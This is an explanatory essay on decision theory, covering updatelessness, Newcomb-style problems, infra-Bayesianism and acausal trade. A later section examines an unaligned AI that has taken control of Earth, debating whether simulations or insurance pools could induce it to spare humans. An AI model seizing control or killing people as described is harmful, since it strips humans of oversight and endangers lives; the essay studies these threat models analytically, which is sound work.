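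A predicted choice can also decide whether the agent survives. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying in a desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $100 on arrival. Once in the city, he gains nothing by paying. Suppose that living without paying is worth 0.5 to him, living after paying is worth 0.4 and dying is worth 0. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. An updateless hitchhiker pays, for the same reason that he would leave the visible $1,000.

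### Prometheus and his blueprints

The hitchhiker's policy affects whether he survives, while *You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011) describes a case where a person's policy affects whether they are ever created. Omega offers someone two boxes, A and B, each holding $100. They may take both or only Box B, and the choice has no other consequences. Omega also reveals that a god called Prometheus created this person. Prometheus looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only the people he expected to take Box B alone in this situation. His forecasts were very good, though not perfect.

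Someone who takes only one transparent box to get a million dollars seems to have the same reason to leave Box A. Suppose Prometheus creates 95% of those who would take one box and 5% of those who would take both. Let *v* be the dollar value of the rest of the person's life, compared with never existing. Under the prior, the policy of taking one box is worth 0.95 × (*v* + $100) and the policy of taking both is worth 0.05 × (*v* + $200).

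If *v* is zero, one-boxing is worth $95 and two-boxing is worth $10. Someone who places no value on existence itself should therefore still take only Box B, because only people who exist collect any money. A happy life makes *v* positive and widens the gap. If *v* is −$1,000, one-boxing is worth −$855 and two-boxing is worth −$40, so a person who would rather never have existed should take both boxes. The calculation requires comparing existence with non-existence, and Fallenstein couldn't find that comparison in the ordinary idea of learning from evidence.

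The natural reply is that anyone able to think about the offer already exists. Prometheus finished with the blueprints long before, so taking the extra $100 can't affect whether that person exists. One commenter used a more extreme example to show the harm in ignoring this. Suppose the choice is between horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose mutilation. If he is right 99.99% of the time and the blueprints are evenly divided between the two types, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money. The commenter would take the money because he already knows which kind of person he is.

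He is right that taking the money wouldn't make him vanish. But a two-boxer in front of a full transparent box reasons the same way, and so does the hitchhiker who refuses to pay once he is in the city. Each treats an observation as settling the matter and ignores his policy's effect on how likely that observation was. The reply is therefore an argument for updating in general, not just in the Prometheus case, and an updateless agent who accepted it would also have to give up the million.

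It also doesn't matter that Prometheus acted before the person was born, because Omega could fill the boxes a century early without changing Newcomb's problem. If Prometheus made his prediction by simulating the grown person's choice, someone considering the offer might be that simulation, in which case Prometheus has not yet decided whether to create the person.

The mutilation example shows how much updatelessness can require of a person. If both lives are better than never existing, an updateless person chooses mutilation unless the rich life is at least 9,999 times as valuable to them as the mutilated one. Fallenstein's example of destroying humanity for the sake of a purple star shows the same thing.

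### Does natural selection predict anyone?

HonoreDB used Prometheus to lead up to natural selection, which really did produce people. We say that a knife has a handle so that its user can hold it, and that people have eyebrows to keep sweat out of their eyes. Taken literally, these explanations let later events influence earlier ones. In fact, a process that tends to produce designs that turn out to be useful links the two. Natural selection is such a process, and it favours designs that reproduce.

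HonoreDB therefore suggested that anyone who one-boxes should similarly accept that they exist because they are going to have many children, and that they should then sacrifice some of their other aims, including moral ones, to have more. HonoreDB found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

Most of the replies agreed that natural selection doesn't predict anything. It produces the descendants of organisms that reproduced. It contains no model of a particular descendant and runs no computation that resembles the descendant's reasoning, so choosing to remain childless doesn't make your own birth any less likely. The influence *a* − *b* in the hospital case's condition for paying would therefore be zero here.

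HonoreDB wasn't fully convinced, because a predictor can work without understanding the person it predicts. Suppose Omega finds the past player who most resembles the agent and fills an opaque box only if that player took one box. If 95% of players choose as their match did, an EDT agent values one-boxing at $950,000 and two-boxing at $51,000. It would assign the same values if the predictor modelled the agent and was right 95% of the time. An FDT agent would first want to know whether the match chose by similar reasoning or merely shares the agent's age or accent.

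One commenter tried to use this example against the argument from evolution. The past players in that case are the agent's parents, and the agent already knows what they chose, because otherwise it wouldn't exist. The probability that the box is full is therefore 1, and the 5% of people who depart from their parents' choice lose nothing by doing so. Another reader answered that the same logic would lead to taking both boxes in every transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent can't use that logic, but it can still point out that its ancestors, unlike Prometheus, didn't act on a forecast of its reasoning.

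The smoking lesion problem is a closer comparison. In that problem, one lesion causes both the enjoyment of smoking and cancer. A commenter matched the cases part by part.

| Smoking lesion | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Smoking | Acting on moral aims against one's evolved drives |
| Not smoking | Giving in to those drives and having as many children as possible |
| Having the lesion | Carrying genes that favour moral aims, which made one's birth less likely |
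| Not having the lesion | Carrying genes that favour reproduction, which made it more likely |

Giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion, and having children doesn't change what one's ancestors did. A theory such as FDT, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, can therefore recommend disregarding what natural selection favours.

The comparison depends on how the genes work. In the lesion problem, the genes produce an urge, and once someone has noticed the urge, their decision adds no further evidence about their genes. If a gene instead shaped all of a person's reasoning about children, ancestors who carried it would have reached their decisions in the same way, and the case would look more like Newcomb's problem. One reader argued along these lines that a person with a gene for childlessness could have no ancestors who carried it. Another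 replied that real childless people have ancestors who carried the same genes and had children anyway.

Another commenter described a planet where HonoreDB's argument might succeed. Conditions there stay almost the same for a huge number of generations, and no generation can leave messages for the next. Everyone faces the choice their ancestors faced and has the same resources for thinking about it, so selection can act on how people reason about this problem. On Earth, our ancestors lived in different conditions and had never heard of Newcomb's problem, so any dependence between their decisions and ours must be weak. Even HonoreDB said that people should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they value.

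### Parents who reasoned alike

Parents fit the role of Prometheus better than evolution does, and HonoreDB acknowledged that they might have been a better example. Some couples have a child only because they are justifiably confident that it will turn out a certain way, and in a few cases what they expect is repugnant. HonoreDB also noticed that the argument would give an AI a reason to do what its creators intended. But human parents mostly guess from coarse traits like family resemblance and upbringing, before there is any reasoning to model, so the child's later choice has little influence on their guess.

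Schwarz's Procreation case doesn't need a forecast, because the parent reasons as the child does. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he highly values existing, even miserably. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT recommended declining to anyone in that position, not just what would happen if he himself declined. If FDT did recommend declining, his father would probably have declined too.

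Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life with children is worth 60 and a good life without them is worth 100. Let *s* be the probability that his father followed FDT in the same situation and would not have had him if it had advised against children. If FDT recommends procreating, he gets 60. If it recommends declining, his expected value is 100 × (1 − *s*). He should therefore procreate whenever *s* is greater than 0.4. A CDT agent in his place declines and has the better life, which Schwarz counts against FDT.

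Defenders of FDT object that the comparison is unfair because the CDT agent owes his existence to a father who followed FDT. They propose a version in which father and son follow the same theory. A CDT father would then have declined to have children, and there would be no son to enjoy a good life. One defender also answers the reply that the son already exists, arguing that if the son is certain to decide as his father did, his birth implies that he will have children too. He learns his own choice from his birth, much as the agent with the shares learns its choice from the box.

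This answer works only if father and son match perfectly. It leaves open what the son should think if he finds himself alive and firmly resolved not to have children.

### An observation that should never happen

The transparent boxes raise the same puzzle if Omega never errs. An agent that takes both boxes whenever it sees a full one will never see a full one. If it does see one, the agent might conclude that Omega can err, that the agent itself is wrong about what it will do, or that it exists only in Omega's reasoning about it.

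EDT has trouble evaluating the option of taking both boxes after seeing a full one. It evaluates an act by the probabilities that hold if the agent performs it. But an agent certain that Omega is perfect assigns zero probability to seeing a full box and taking both, so calculating what to expect in that case would mean dividing by zero. An updateless agent can avoid this by comparing whole policies. It can rank the policy of taking both because that policy leads to an empty box and $1,000. But this comparison relies on the permissive standard that Demski prefers, under which the predictor can respond to what the agent would do after an observation it never makes.

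Learning from experience adds a difficulty, because an agent that learns normally abandons a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis ruled out. If "Omega is perfect" rules out a full box for an agent like this one, then seeing a full box gives the agent a reason to stop believing that Omega is perfect, and the case for leaving the $1,000 depended on that belief. Infra-Bayesianism offers a more precise way to ask whether an agent can be both updateless and a good learner here.

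### Judging by the worst case

For an ordinary Bayesian agent, a hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that could happen. The world is usually too complicated for any agent to hold an accurate hypothesis of this kind. To deal with this, Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of distributions. The hypothesis that every odd-numbered digit in a string is 0, for example, is the set of all distributions under which those digits are always 0, and it gives no odds for the even-numbered digits. The agent judges each policy by its expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy that does best by this measure.

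This suits problems with predictors, because an agent may have no basis for assigning probabilities to Omega's forecasts and can instead treat each one as a separate possibility. But in the original Newcomb's problem, this alone would give the wrong result. Two-boxing always pays at least $1,000, while one-boxing pays nothing in the worst case, where Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

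The founders solved this by giving the best possible reward to any branch in which the agent's act contradicts the forecast. They call this imaginary reward Nirvana. Because the agent judges a policy only by its worst case, a branch that ends in Nirvana never counts against the policy.

| Policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
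| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A critic complained that this trick only returns what its designer put in, because if mistaken forecasts are impossible, one could just exclude them. Kosoy replied that newer versions don't need an imaginary reward. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* lets the probabilities in a hypothesis add up to less than one and treats the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. A contradiction has the same effect as Nirvana because the agent tries to minimise its losses and a contradiction adds none.

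Kosoy also thought the critic had missed the point, which is learning. CDT and EDT start from an agent that already knows how its world works. An infra-Bayesian agent can begin with many hypotheses and play the game repeatedly. If one of those hypotheses describes Newcomb's problem correctly, the agent has to settle on one-boxing to do well by its own standard.

The same method pays in counterfactual mugging. Let Nirvana be worth $10,000, the largest prize in the game.

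| Policy | Forecast: pays | Forecast: refuses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

If Omega wrongly predicts that a paying agent will refuse, the agent gets nothing when it wins the toss. When it loses, it pays, which contradicts the prediction and sends it to Nirvana, so its average payoff is $5,000. A correct prediction gives it $4,950, which is the worst case, so the agent evaluates paying as an updateless agent would.

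### Pseudocausal and acausal problems

The method breaks down for the transparent boxes when Omega is perfect and considers what the agent would do with a full one.

| Policy | Forecast: one if full | Forecast: both if full | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both either way | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The problem is in the first row. Omega has wrongly forecast that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were full, so it has left the large box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as Omega forecast for that situation. It would contradict the forecast only if it saw a full box, and the forecast prevents that. Nirvana therefore never comes into play, both policies have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would earn it a million. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy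 infra-Bayesianism* notes that the agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

Infra-Bayesians call a problem pseudocausal if this can't happen. More exactly, there must be a best policy P such that any policy Q is equally good if Q acts as P would in every situation Q can lead to. The policy of always taking both boxes leads only to an empty box. In that situation it does what the best policy would do, but it earns $999,000 less, so the problem isn't pseudocausal. It is fully acausal, because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

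Diffractor's informal test is whether a mispredicted agent has a good chance of reaching the situation where it can prove the forecast wrong. The table applies this test to an agent that follows the best policy, and includes a version of the scandal case. In this version, a house has a 1% chance of having termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and an honest blackmailer asks for $1,000. A policy of paying loses $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing loses $10,000.

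| Problem | Best policy | Mistaken forecast | Chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Takes both | 1 |
| Termite blackmail | Refuse | Pays | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuses | 0.5 |
| Transparent boxes, forecast about an empty box | One if empty, both if full | Both if empty | 1 |
| Transparent boxes, forecast about a full box | One if full | Both if full | 0 |
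| Prometheus, if he never errs | Take Box B alone | Takes both | 0 |

Prometheus's case fails the test in the same way as the full box. If he wrongly expects someone to take both boxes, that person never exists and so can't show him that he was mistaken.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a general theorem for pseudocausal problems. If an agent plays such a problem repeatedly and cares enough about later rounds, the policies that are best by the infra-Bayesian standard become best for the problem itself. The post describes the result as an approximation to FDT that a programmer could run. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also discusses Newcomb's problem and states that CDT and EDT both fail to capture its causal structure accurately. That version of the problem has an opaque large box,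 so it isn't the hard case. Kosoy has also put FDT and the infra-Bayesian theory into a common formalism, which she presented at a 2025 conference.

### Being too updateless

Kosoy leaned towards the view that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal. To succeed, an agent would have to keep following the policy recommended by a hypothesis after seeing something to which the hypothesis assigns zero probability, which she called being "too updateless". An agent that learns has to drop the hypothesis at that point and act on its remaining ones.

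Kosoy presented this as a question of fairness. Yudkowsky had already observed that a decision problem can reward any arbitrary trait, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, and that failing such a problem doesn't make an agent irrational. Any theory therefore needs an account of which problems are fair tests. Kosoy proposed that a fair problem should be pseudocausal, since otherwise agents can't learn to solve it. She was willing to give up some consistency between an agent's earlier and later standpoints for this. Her critic thought learning agents should solve problems that aren't pseudocausal, despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but she didn't have a proof.

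She then corrected part of this. Her view had drawn on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory, and she realised that pseudocausality isn't quite the right condition for that theory. In a simple repeated version of the transparent problem, an agent following the physicalist theory would take only one box when both are full, but it would still differ from UDT in more complicated cases.

In Kosoy's example, the agent presses button A or B and then faces Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would take just one box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent takes one box. An agent following the physicalist theory might take both, because it regards a version of itself that pressed the button it never meant to press as "not really me", and therefore as something nobody can predict. The correction changes which problems such agents can handle, but they still don't always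 act as UDT agents would.

### A predictor that sometimes errs

A little noise makes the transparent-box problem pseudocausal again. Suppose that Omega mistakenly fills the large box with probability *ε* when the agent would take both boxes on seeing them full. Always taking both is worth $1,000 + *ε* × $1,000,000, and taking only the large box when both are full is worth $1,000,000, so an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 as long as *ε* is below 0.999. EDT no longer has to divide by zero, because a two-boxer can now see a full box, but an agent following it still takes both. A policy that is better *ex ante* doesn't protect the agent from seeing a mistake, and in a case called Bomb, the agent dies if it follows that policy.

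For an infra-Bayesian agent, the effect of noise depends on the value of Nirvana. If Nirvana is infinitely good, any chance of reaching it makes a forecast infinitely good for the agent. With noise, a mistaken forecast of two-boxing leaves some chance that the box is full, in which case the agent would contradict the forecast by taking one box and so reach Nirvana. The worst case is therefore the correct forecast, and the agent takes only one box when it sees that the box is full, even in a single game.

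Diffractor prefers a finite reward, which fits better with the mathematics of learning. Let the reward be $1,001,000, the most anyone can win, and let *ε* be 1%. An agent that would take one box from a full pair then has a worst case of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent that always takes both has the same worst case, because it actually collects $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it sees a full box. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two policies in a single noisy game.

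Repeating the game breaks the tie. If Omega kept forecasting two-boxing for an agent that would leave the $1,000, it would eventually fill the box by accident, and the agent would contradict the forecast. The chance that this hasn't happened after *n* games is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 1%, it is about 37% after 100 games and below 0.1% after 700. As the mistaken forecast gradually stops being a credible worst case, the value of the better policy approaches $1,000,000 a game, while the value of always taking both boxes stays at $11,000.

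The more reliable the predictor, the longer this takes. If *ε* is one in a million, it takes nearly seven million games to bring the chance below 0.1%. The result also assumes that the agent stays around to play them all, so it doesn't help with a choice that someone faces only once, such as the one Prometheus set.

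## Can agents trade with others who do not exist in their world?

In the hospital case, only the collector acted on a prediction of the other party. If each side predicts the other, the two can bargain. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot interact, in which each acts on a prediction of the other.

### A bargain without contact

Suppose two agents live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. One cares only about hospitals and the other only about libraries, wherever these are. Each has $100. Where the hospital agent lives, $100 does 1 unit of good for hospitals or 3 for libraries. Where the library agent lives, it does 1 unit for libraries or 3 for hospitals. Each cell of the table gives the good done for hospitals, then the good done for libraries.

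| | Library agent funds hospitals | Library agent funds libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital agent funds libraries | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Hospital agent funds hospitals | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents do better by funding each other's cause than by funding their own, but each would do best by accepting a gift and giving nothing. Nobody can enforce the bargain, and neither agent will ever find out what the other did.

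The hospital agent has to predict how much the library agent's gift depends on its own policy. If the library agent would give in any case, the hospital agent should keep its money for hospitals and collect 4 units. If a policy of giving raises the probability of the library agent's gift by *d*, the hospital agent gives up 1 unit and gains 3*d*, so it should give if *d* is more than 1/3. The library agent faces the same calculation. A CDT agent never gives, because its gift doesn't cause the other's. An agent that takes logical dependence into account keeps its side of the bargain because, if it were going to cheat, the other agent would probably have foreseen this and given nothing.

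Each agent has to predict an agent that is predicting it, and if they tried to do this by running simulations of each other, they would never finish. Andrew Critch, a researcher who has proved theorems about acausal trade, points out that they can prove things about each other instead. Let B be the statement that both agents give, and let C be the statement "if B is provable, then B is true". Suppose that each agent gives if it can prove C, and that each knows the other follows this rule. A result called Payor's lemma then shows that both give:

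1. If B is true, C is true as well, because C claims only that B is true under a certain condition.
2. Therefore, if B is provable, C is provable.
3. If C is provable, both agents find a proof and give, which makes B true.
4. It follows from steps 2 and 3 that if B is provable, B is true. This is C.
5. The first four steps prove C, so C is provable.
6. By step 3, B is true.

### One world each

The model at the start of *Acausal trade*, a series of posts from 2017, puts agents in separate rooms. Each agent exists only with some probability, acts only in its own room, and can lower its own utility to raise another agent's. When the library agent exists with probability *e*, the hospital agent should give if 3*de* is more than 1. If *e* is 1/2, *d* must be more than 2/3. The risk that a partner doesn't exist lowers the expected return from giving in the same way as the risk that it doesn't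 deliver.

Now suppose the hospital agent is certain that its partner doesn't exist. Long ago, a fair coin flip decided which of the two would exist. It landed heads, so the hospital agent exists. If it had landed tails, only the library agent would have existed. Whichever agent exists gives if it predicts that the other would have given.

Under the prior, the hospital agent's policy of giving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, and its policy of keeping the money is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. But once the agent takes its own existence into account, giving is worth 0 and keeping is worth 1. When both agents existed, an EDT agent could have traded, since it might have taken its own gift as evidence that the other agent would give too, but here it knows there is no other gift.

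Both agents have to be updateless about which world is actual, and each has to be able to predict this about the other. If only the hospital agent were updateless, the library agent would update on finding itself alive after tails and keep its money. The hospital agent could predict this, and would then have nothing to gain by giving. Each agent must also care about its cause in a world that it will never see.

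### Whose prior, and on what terms?

The two worlds needn't be equally likely for both agents to gain. If the hospital agent's world has prior probability *p*, the hospital agent gains from a full exchange when 3(1 − *p*) is more than *p*, and the library agent gains when 3*p* is more than 1 − *p*. Both gain only if *p* is between 1/4 and 3/4.

This assumes that the agents share a prior, though they can't meet to compare their reasons for thinking one world more likely than the other. Suppose each gives its own world a probability of 0.8, perhaps because that world's laws of physics seem simpler to it. Each then expects to lose 0.8 and gain 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 by giving, so neither gives. Both would have given if they had thought the worlds equally likely.

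Smaller gifts can make some lopsided trades worthwhile for both agents. Suppose both agree that *p* is 0.9, and the library agent offers its whole $100 in exchange for part of the hospital agent's. Any part between about $3.70 and $33 leaves both better off under the prior. The hospital agent gets nearly all the benefit at the bottom of that range, and the library agent does at the top. Human traders would haggle over the amount, but these agents can only predict each other's idea of a fair split. If the hospital agent would give at most $5 and the library agent insists on $20, they don't trade. *Acausal trade* avoids the problem by assuming that a fair deal brings both sides the same benefit.

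### Insurance that comes too late

The coin could have had far more than two sides, one for each agent that might have existed. Suppose all these agents, with every possible set of values, had agreed in advance on what each should do if it turned out to exist. They would have wanted the policy that was best on average over everyone they might have been. Such a policy tends towards all of them maximising one shared utility function, a weighted sum of everybody's. If the hospital agent's $100 could do 10 units of good by the standards of a possible agent that loves statues, and the deal gives both agents equal weight, the hospital agent would have to build statues, even if nothing that loves statues ever exists.

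Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues that an agent has no reason to honour a deal like this. In counterfactual mugging, an agent can profit from committing itself before the toss, and he thinks any reasonable agent will have done so early on. But this deal would require the agent to commit itself before it existed, which it can't do.

Suppose Omega tells someone that there was a 50% chance they would have been born with radically different values, which they find stupid. By the time they can consider whether to promote those values, they already know which values they have, so they would give something up and get nothing in return. Armstrong says that insurance against never existing "always arrives too late". If simulations of both possible people had negotiated beforehand, a deal would have benefited the simulations, but still not the person who was born. Someone who isn't sure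 whether they are one of the simulations may therefore have a reason to agree to the deal.

He allows two exceptions. If a large network of agents enforced the deal, keeping it could benefit an agent in the ordinary way. And if other possible worlds are real and an agent cares about them, it should trade with their inhabitants as it would with those in distant parts of its own world.

Armstrong measures profit ex post, so an agent that is already updateless about its existence won't find this argument persuasive. But the argument does show how such an agent differs from one that only prepares for muggings. Like the people who have always seen a blue sky, an agent has never been in doubt about its own existence, so it has never had a chance to commit itself while in doubt. If it refuses deals made as if before it existed, it never has a profit motive to change its mind. Any such trades would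 be between agents that began updateless, or that care about worlds where they don't exist for some other reason.

### Small networks and unusual agents

Armstrong found that most of the difficulties with acausal trade were practical, though he had expected subtle theoretical questions. In one, which he calls the double decrease, a network with fewer members has fewer contributors, and each contributes less because it gets less in return.

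In a simple model, halving the number of partners cuts what each member receives to a quarter. Suppose that each member puts effort *x* into helping its partners, which lowers its own utility by *x*²/2 and raises each partner's by *x*. If all members follow the same policy and each has ten partners, the policy is worth 10*x* − *x*²/2 to each member. The best effort is then 10, and each member receives 100 and gives up 50. With five partners, the best effort is 5, and each member receives 25 and gives up 12.5.

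Unusual agents get little from such a network. Other agents can learn about them only from the general conditions of the universe, such as how likely life is to evolve. An agent of a rare type can infer from its own existence that its type is probably less rare than it seemed, but only agents of that type can make this inference, so nobody else will offer them more. Being unusual also frees them from pressure to contribute. Armstrong imagines that humans give control of humanity's resources to one person who, by coincidence, makes decisions in a way unrelated to everyone else's. Distant agents base their treatment of humanity on what humans are usually like, so this person can defect without losing anything. Humanity can't plan to exploit this, because distant agents could more easily predict a planned exception.

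Some agents may also have goals or ideas of fairness that don't fit with anyone else's, and some designers may deliberately build agents that refuse to trade. But there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway.

### Would an AI pay for what humans would have done?

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) set off a long argument over trade between worlds. Matolcsi considers an AI that has taken control of the Earth and doesn't share human goals. In other worlds, humans build an AI that shares their goals and go on to settle much of the universe. Matolcsi suggests that these successful humans run convincing simulations of societies that are about to build AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world and lets the people there live freely, the humans reward it with ten real planets. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether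 its world is a simulation. By sparing the Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't.

Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade between the worlds where humans succeed and those where they fail. An updateless AI would need no simulations, as long as the humans could predict it. Let *h* be the prior probability that humans succeed. If the humans offer ten planets, the AI should spare the Earth when 10*h* is more than 1 − *h*, which means *h* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If *h* is 1%, the humans have to offer more than 99 planets. Matolcsi doesn't insist on ten planets, and says that the successful humans would offer enough to make up for poor odds.

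The humans give away more planets than they save. Matolcsi concedes that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, in whichever world it occurs. The deal appeals to people who particularly don't want their friends and their friends' children to die. An AI may also give up little by sparing humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its long-run resources by well under a billionth. Matolcsi doesn't expect the deal to prevent killing during the takeover itself, when speed could be worth far more to the AI than a few planets.

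Nate Soares, who had already argued that decision theory wouldn't save humanity from such an AI, objected that simulations added nothing to the trade. He argued that an AI that cares about the outside world doesn't care how many copies of itself exist, while an AI that cares about its own experiences, counted across all its copies, would treat the offer as a kind of threat and ignore it. Other commenters added that if a crowd of copies could sway an AI, anyone else could manipulate it too, and that once the AI controlled the universe, it could run enough simulations to outnumber the humans'. Matolcsi replied that he wanted the offer to work on AIs with less tidy decision theories too, and that a rival would find it harder to match the payments than to run the simulations.

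Soares's main objection was that successful humans might have almost nothing to offer. A 20% chance of success doesn't imply that humans succeed in 20% of the branches of a many-worlds universe, because the 20% may only reflect uncertainty about facts that are already settled. If success would take 75 even-odds quantum events all going the right way, humans succeed in only one part in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², of the branches. Soares estimated that even if the survivors spent everything they had, they would struggle to buy a single star for the others. Matolcsi answered that he didn't believe the odds were nearly that bad, and asked why one should count only the branches that split off today and not those that split off 200 years ago. According to Soares, people in branches that split off late would care about us, but nearly all of them are dead too. Branches that split off early have more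 survivors, but also vastly more doomed worlds for them to rescue.

Soares also doubted that the survivors could work out what to offer the AI in return. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors wouldn't know which of them had killed their relatives. Matolcsi proposed that they sample from the goals such AIs were likely to have. Each AI could then expect its own goals to be about as common among the rewards as among the AIs that took over. They were negotiating a bet on this when Soares conceded the point, accepting that survivors could wait until a nearby alien species was about to launch its own AI and use that AI as their sample.

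The successful humans might also not keep their side of the deal, since they would already have survived and might prefer to use the planets for something else. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance, but Wei Dai replied that nothing people do today could bind their future selves. He compared such a commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Dai's point weakens the deal, because an AI acts only on what it predicts humans would do. Another participant thought that a young AI would estimate a 50% chance that the successful humans would keep their side, and would still take the deal. With ten planets on offer, a 50% chance would raise the required value of *h* from about 9% to about 17%.

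### An insurance pool of civilisations

Other participants proposed mutual insurance in place of the bargain between humans and an AI. Before a civilisation knows whether it will keep control of its AI, it promises that if it succeeds, it will spend a small part of its wealth on rescuing civilisations that failed, by giving their AIs something they want. In return, it can expect rescue if it fails.

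Soares summed up his opponents' case with rough numbers. Each surviving civilisation pays in a millionth of its resources. Suppose that only one in a thousand survives, and that distance, transaction costs and the AI's price eat up another factor of a thousand. A failed civilisation can then still expect payments worth

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one trillionth

of a universe, which may be enough to keep its people alive.

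He doubted that the pool would attract good members. People don't share cancer insurance, he said, with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour the size of a grapefruit. One opponent replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten. Their exchange is an example of the disagreement about updating. A civilisation that knows it is competent loses by joining a pool full of incompetent ones, but from the standpoint of not yet knowing how competent it is, it may gain a great deal.

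Soares didn't reject updatelessness. He expected some competent civilisations to spend resources on lost branches of their own history, because their reasoning doesn't single out one branch as the real one. But he thought the pool was worse than other insurance available to them, such as trading directly with an AI that rogues in their own society might have launched, whose goals they could predict much more accurately. He also found it suspicious that the offer made sense only to a civilisation that didn't think about how competent it was. Failures may also be correlated. If controlling AI is too hard for civilisations like ours, nearly everyone in the pool will make a claim and hardly anyone will contribute. His opponent thought that even in bad cases more than 0.1% of similar civilisations would survive, and that their contributions would cover the rest.

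Another commenter defended trading with agents that turn out not to exist. If an AI's prior gave humans a 15% chance of success, it could keep using that figure even after working out that they had been bound to fail. If humans offered it ten planets for sparing the Earth, it would gain 1.5 planets in expectation and give up 0.85, however few the successful branches really were. The commenter argued that a partner anxious about its chances of surviving will offer generous terms, and that a trader willing to deal with partners that may turn out not to exist has more offers to choose from. But such a trader more often gives something up and gets nothing back, so the terms have to compensate it for that risk. The commenter admitted that insurance is a special case, because people buy it to avoid bad outcomes, and a partner that never existed can't help once the bad outcome has happened.

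All this assumes that the AI cares about more than its own world. Anthony DiGiovanni, replying to Dai in the discussion of Matolcsi's post, said that he intrinsically cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as if he cared about other worlds. An AI with his preferences would keep the planet.

### Why threats don't work like offers

If agents can make offers through predictions, they might also make threats. In the earlier example of agents who live in the same universe, suppose the library agent can ruin 3 units' worth of hospitals near it by sacrificing 1 unit's worth of libraries. The library agent would like the hospital agent to foresee this and fund libraries to prevent it.

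| Hospital agent's policy | Offer: good done for hospitals | Threat: good done for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse, and the library agent foresees this | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse, and the library agent carries out the threat anyway | – | −2 |

An agent known to refuse offers misses the gains from trade, but one known to refuse threats loses nothing if the other side predicts it well, because a threat that won't work only costs the threatener money. Soares similarly describes the threats a sane agent ignores as those that the threatener would have no reason to make if the victim were the sort to refuse, and that the victim would be better off without.

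The last row shows where this protection fails. The library agent might predict badly, or it might have bound itself to carry out its threats whatever it predicts, which gives both sides a reason to commit first. Refusing also requires the agent to tell threats from offers, and that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Under Matolcsi's proposal, even a simulated AI that harms people would get a server to run on, so that it has reason to be glad it was created. He proposes this partly for moral reasons and partly so that AIs won't classify the deal as a threat. Another commenter still thought acausal trade could be frightening enough that people should promise only to think carefully about such schemes later. Matolcsi accepted that he shouldn't make a blanket commitment until someone works out how to handle blackmail.

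### Norms instead of single bargains

Critch thinks this focus on bargains between pairs of agents is a mistake. An agent that seeks a separate deal with every possible partner has to work out what each one wants. It would do better to ask what agents in general would value and produce that, so that many partners reward it at once. Agents can also agree on rules and refuse to trade with those that break them. Critch therefore expects shared norms to matter more than individual trades.

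Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skin, and countries have borders, so almost any agent that reflects on how agents should treat each other will think of a rule against crossing a boundary without consent, and can expect others to think of it too. Agents are much less likely to agree on a taste for paperclips or this year's fashions. Critch thinks moral philosophy has long been doing something roughly similar to this kind of reflection.

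Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of working out their utility functions and merging them, which would produce something like the shared function in Armstrong's analysis. Critch replied that merging leaves an agent vulnerable. The parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and how to deal with anyone who exaggerates its preferences to get a bigger share. They need rules about boundaries to settle such questions before they can merge.

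Dai also suspected that AIs built by accident might make up most of this society, which would make its norms even harder to predict. Critch didn't claim that the norms would protect anyone from such AIs. He pointed out that humans often ignore the norms, and he strongly suspected that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey them either.

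## Do updateless agents do better than agents that update?

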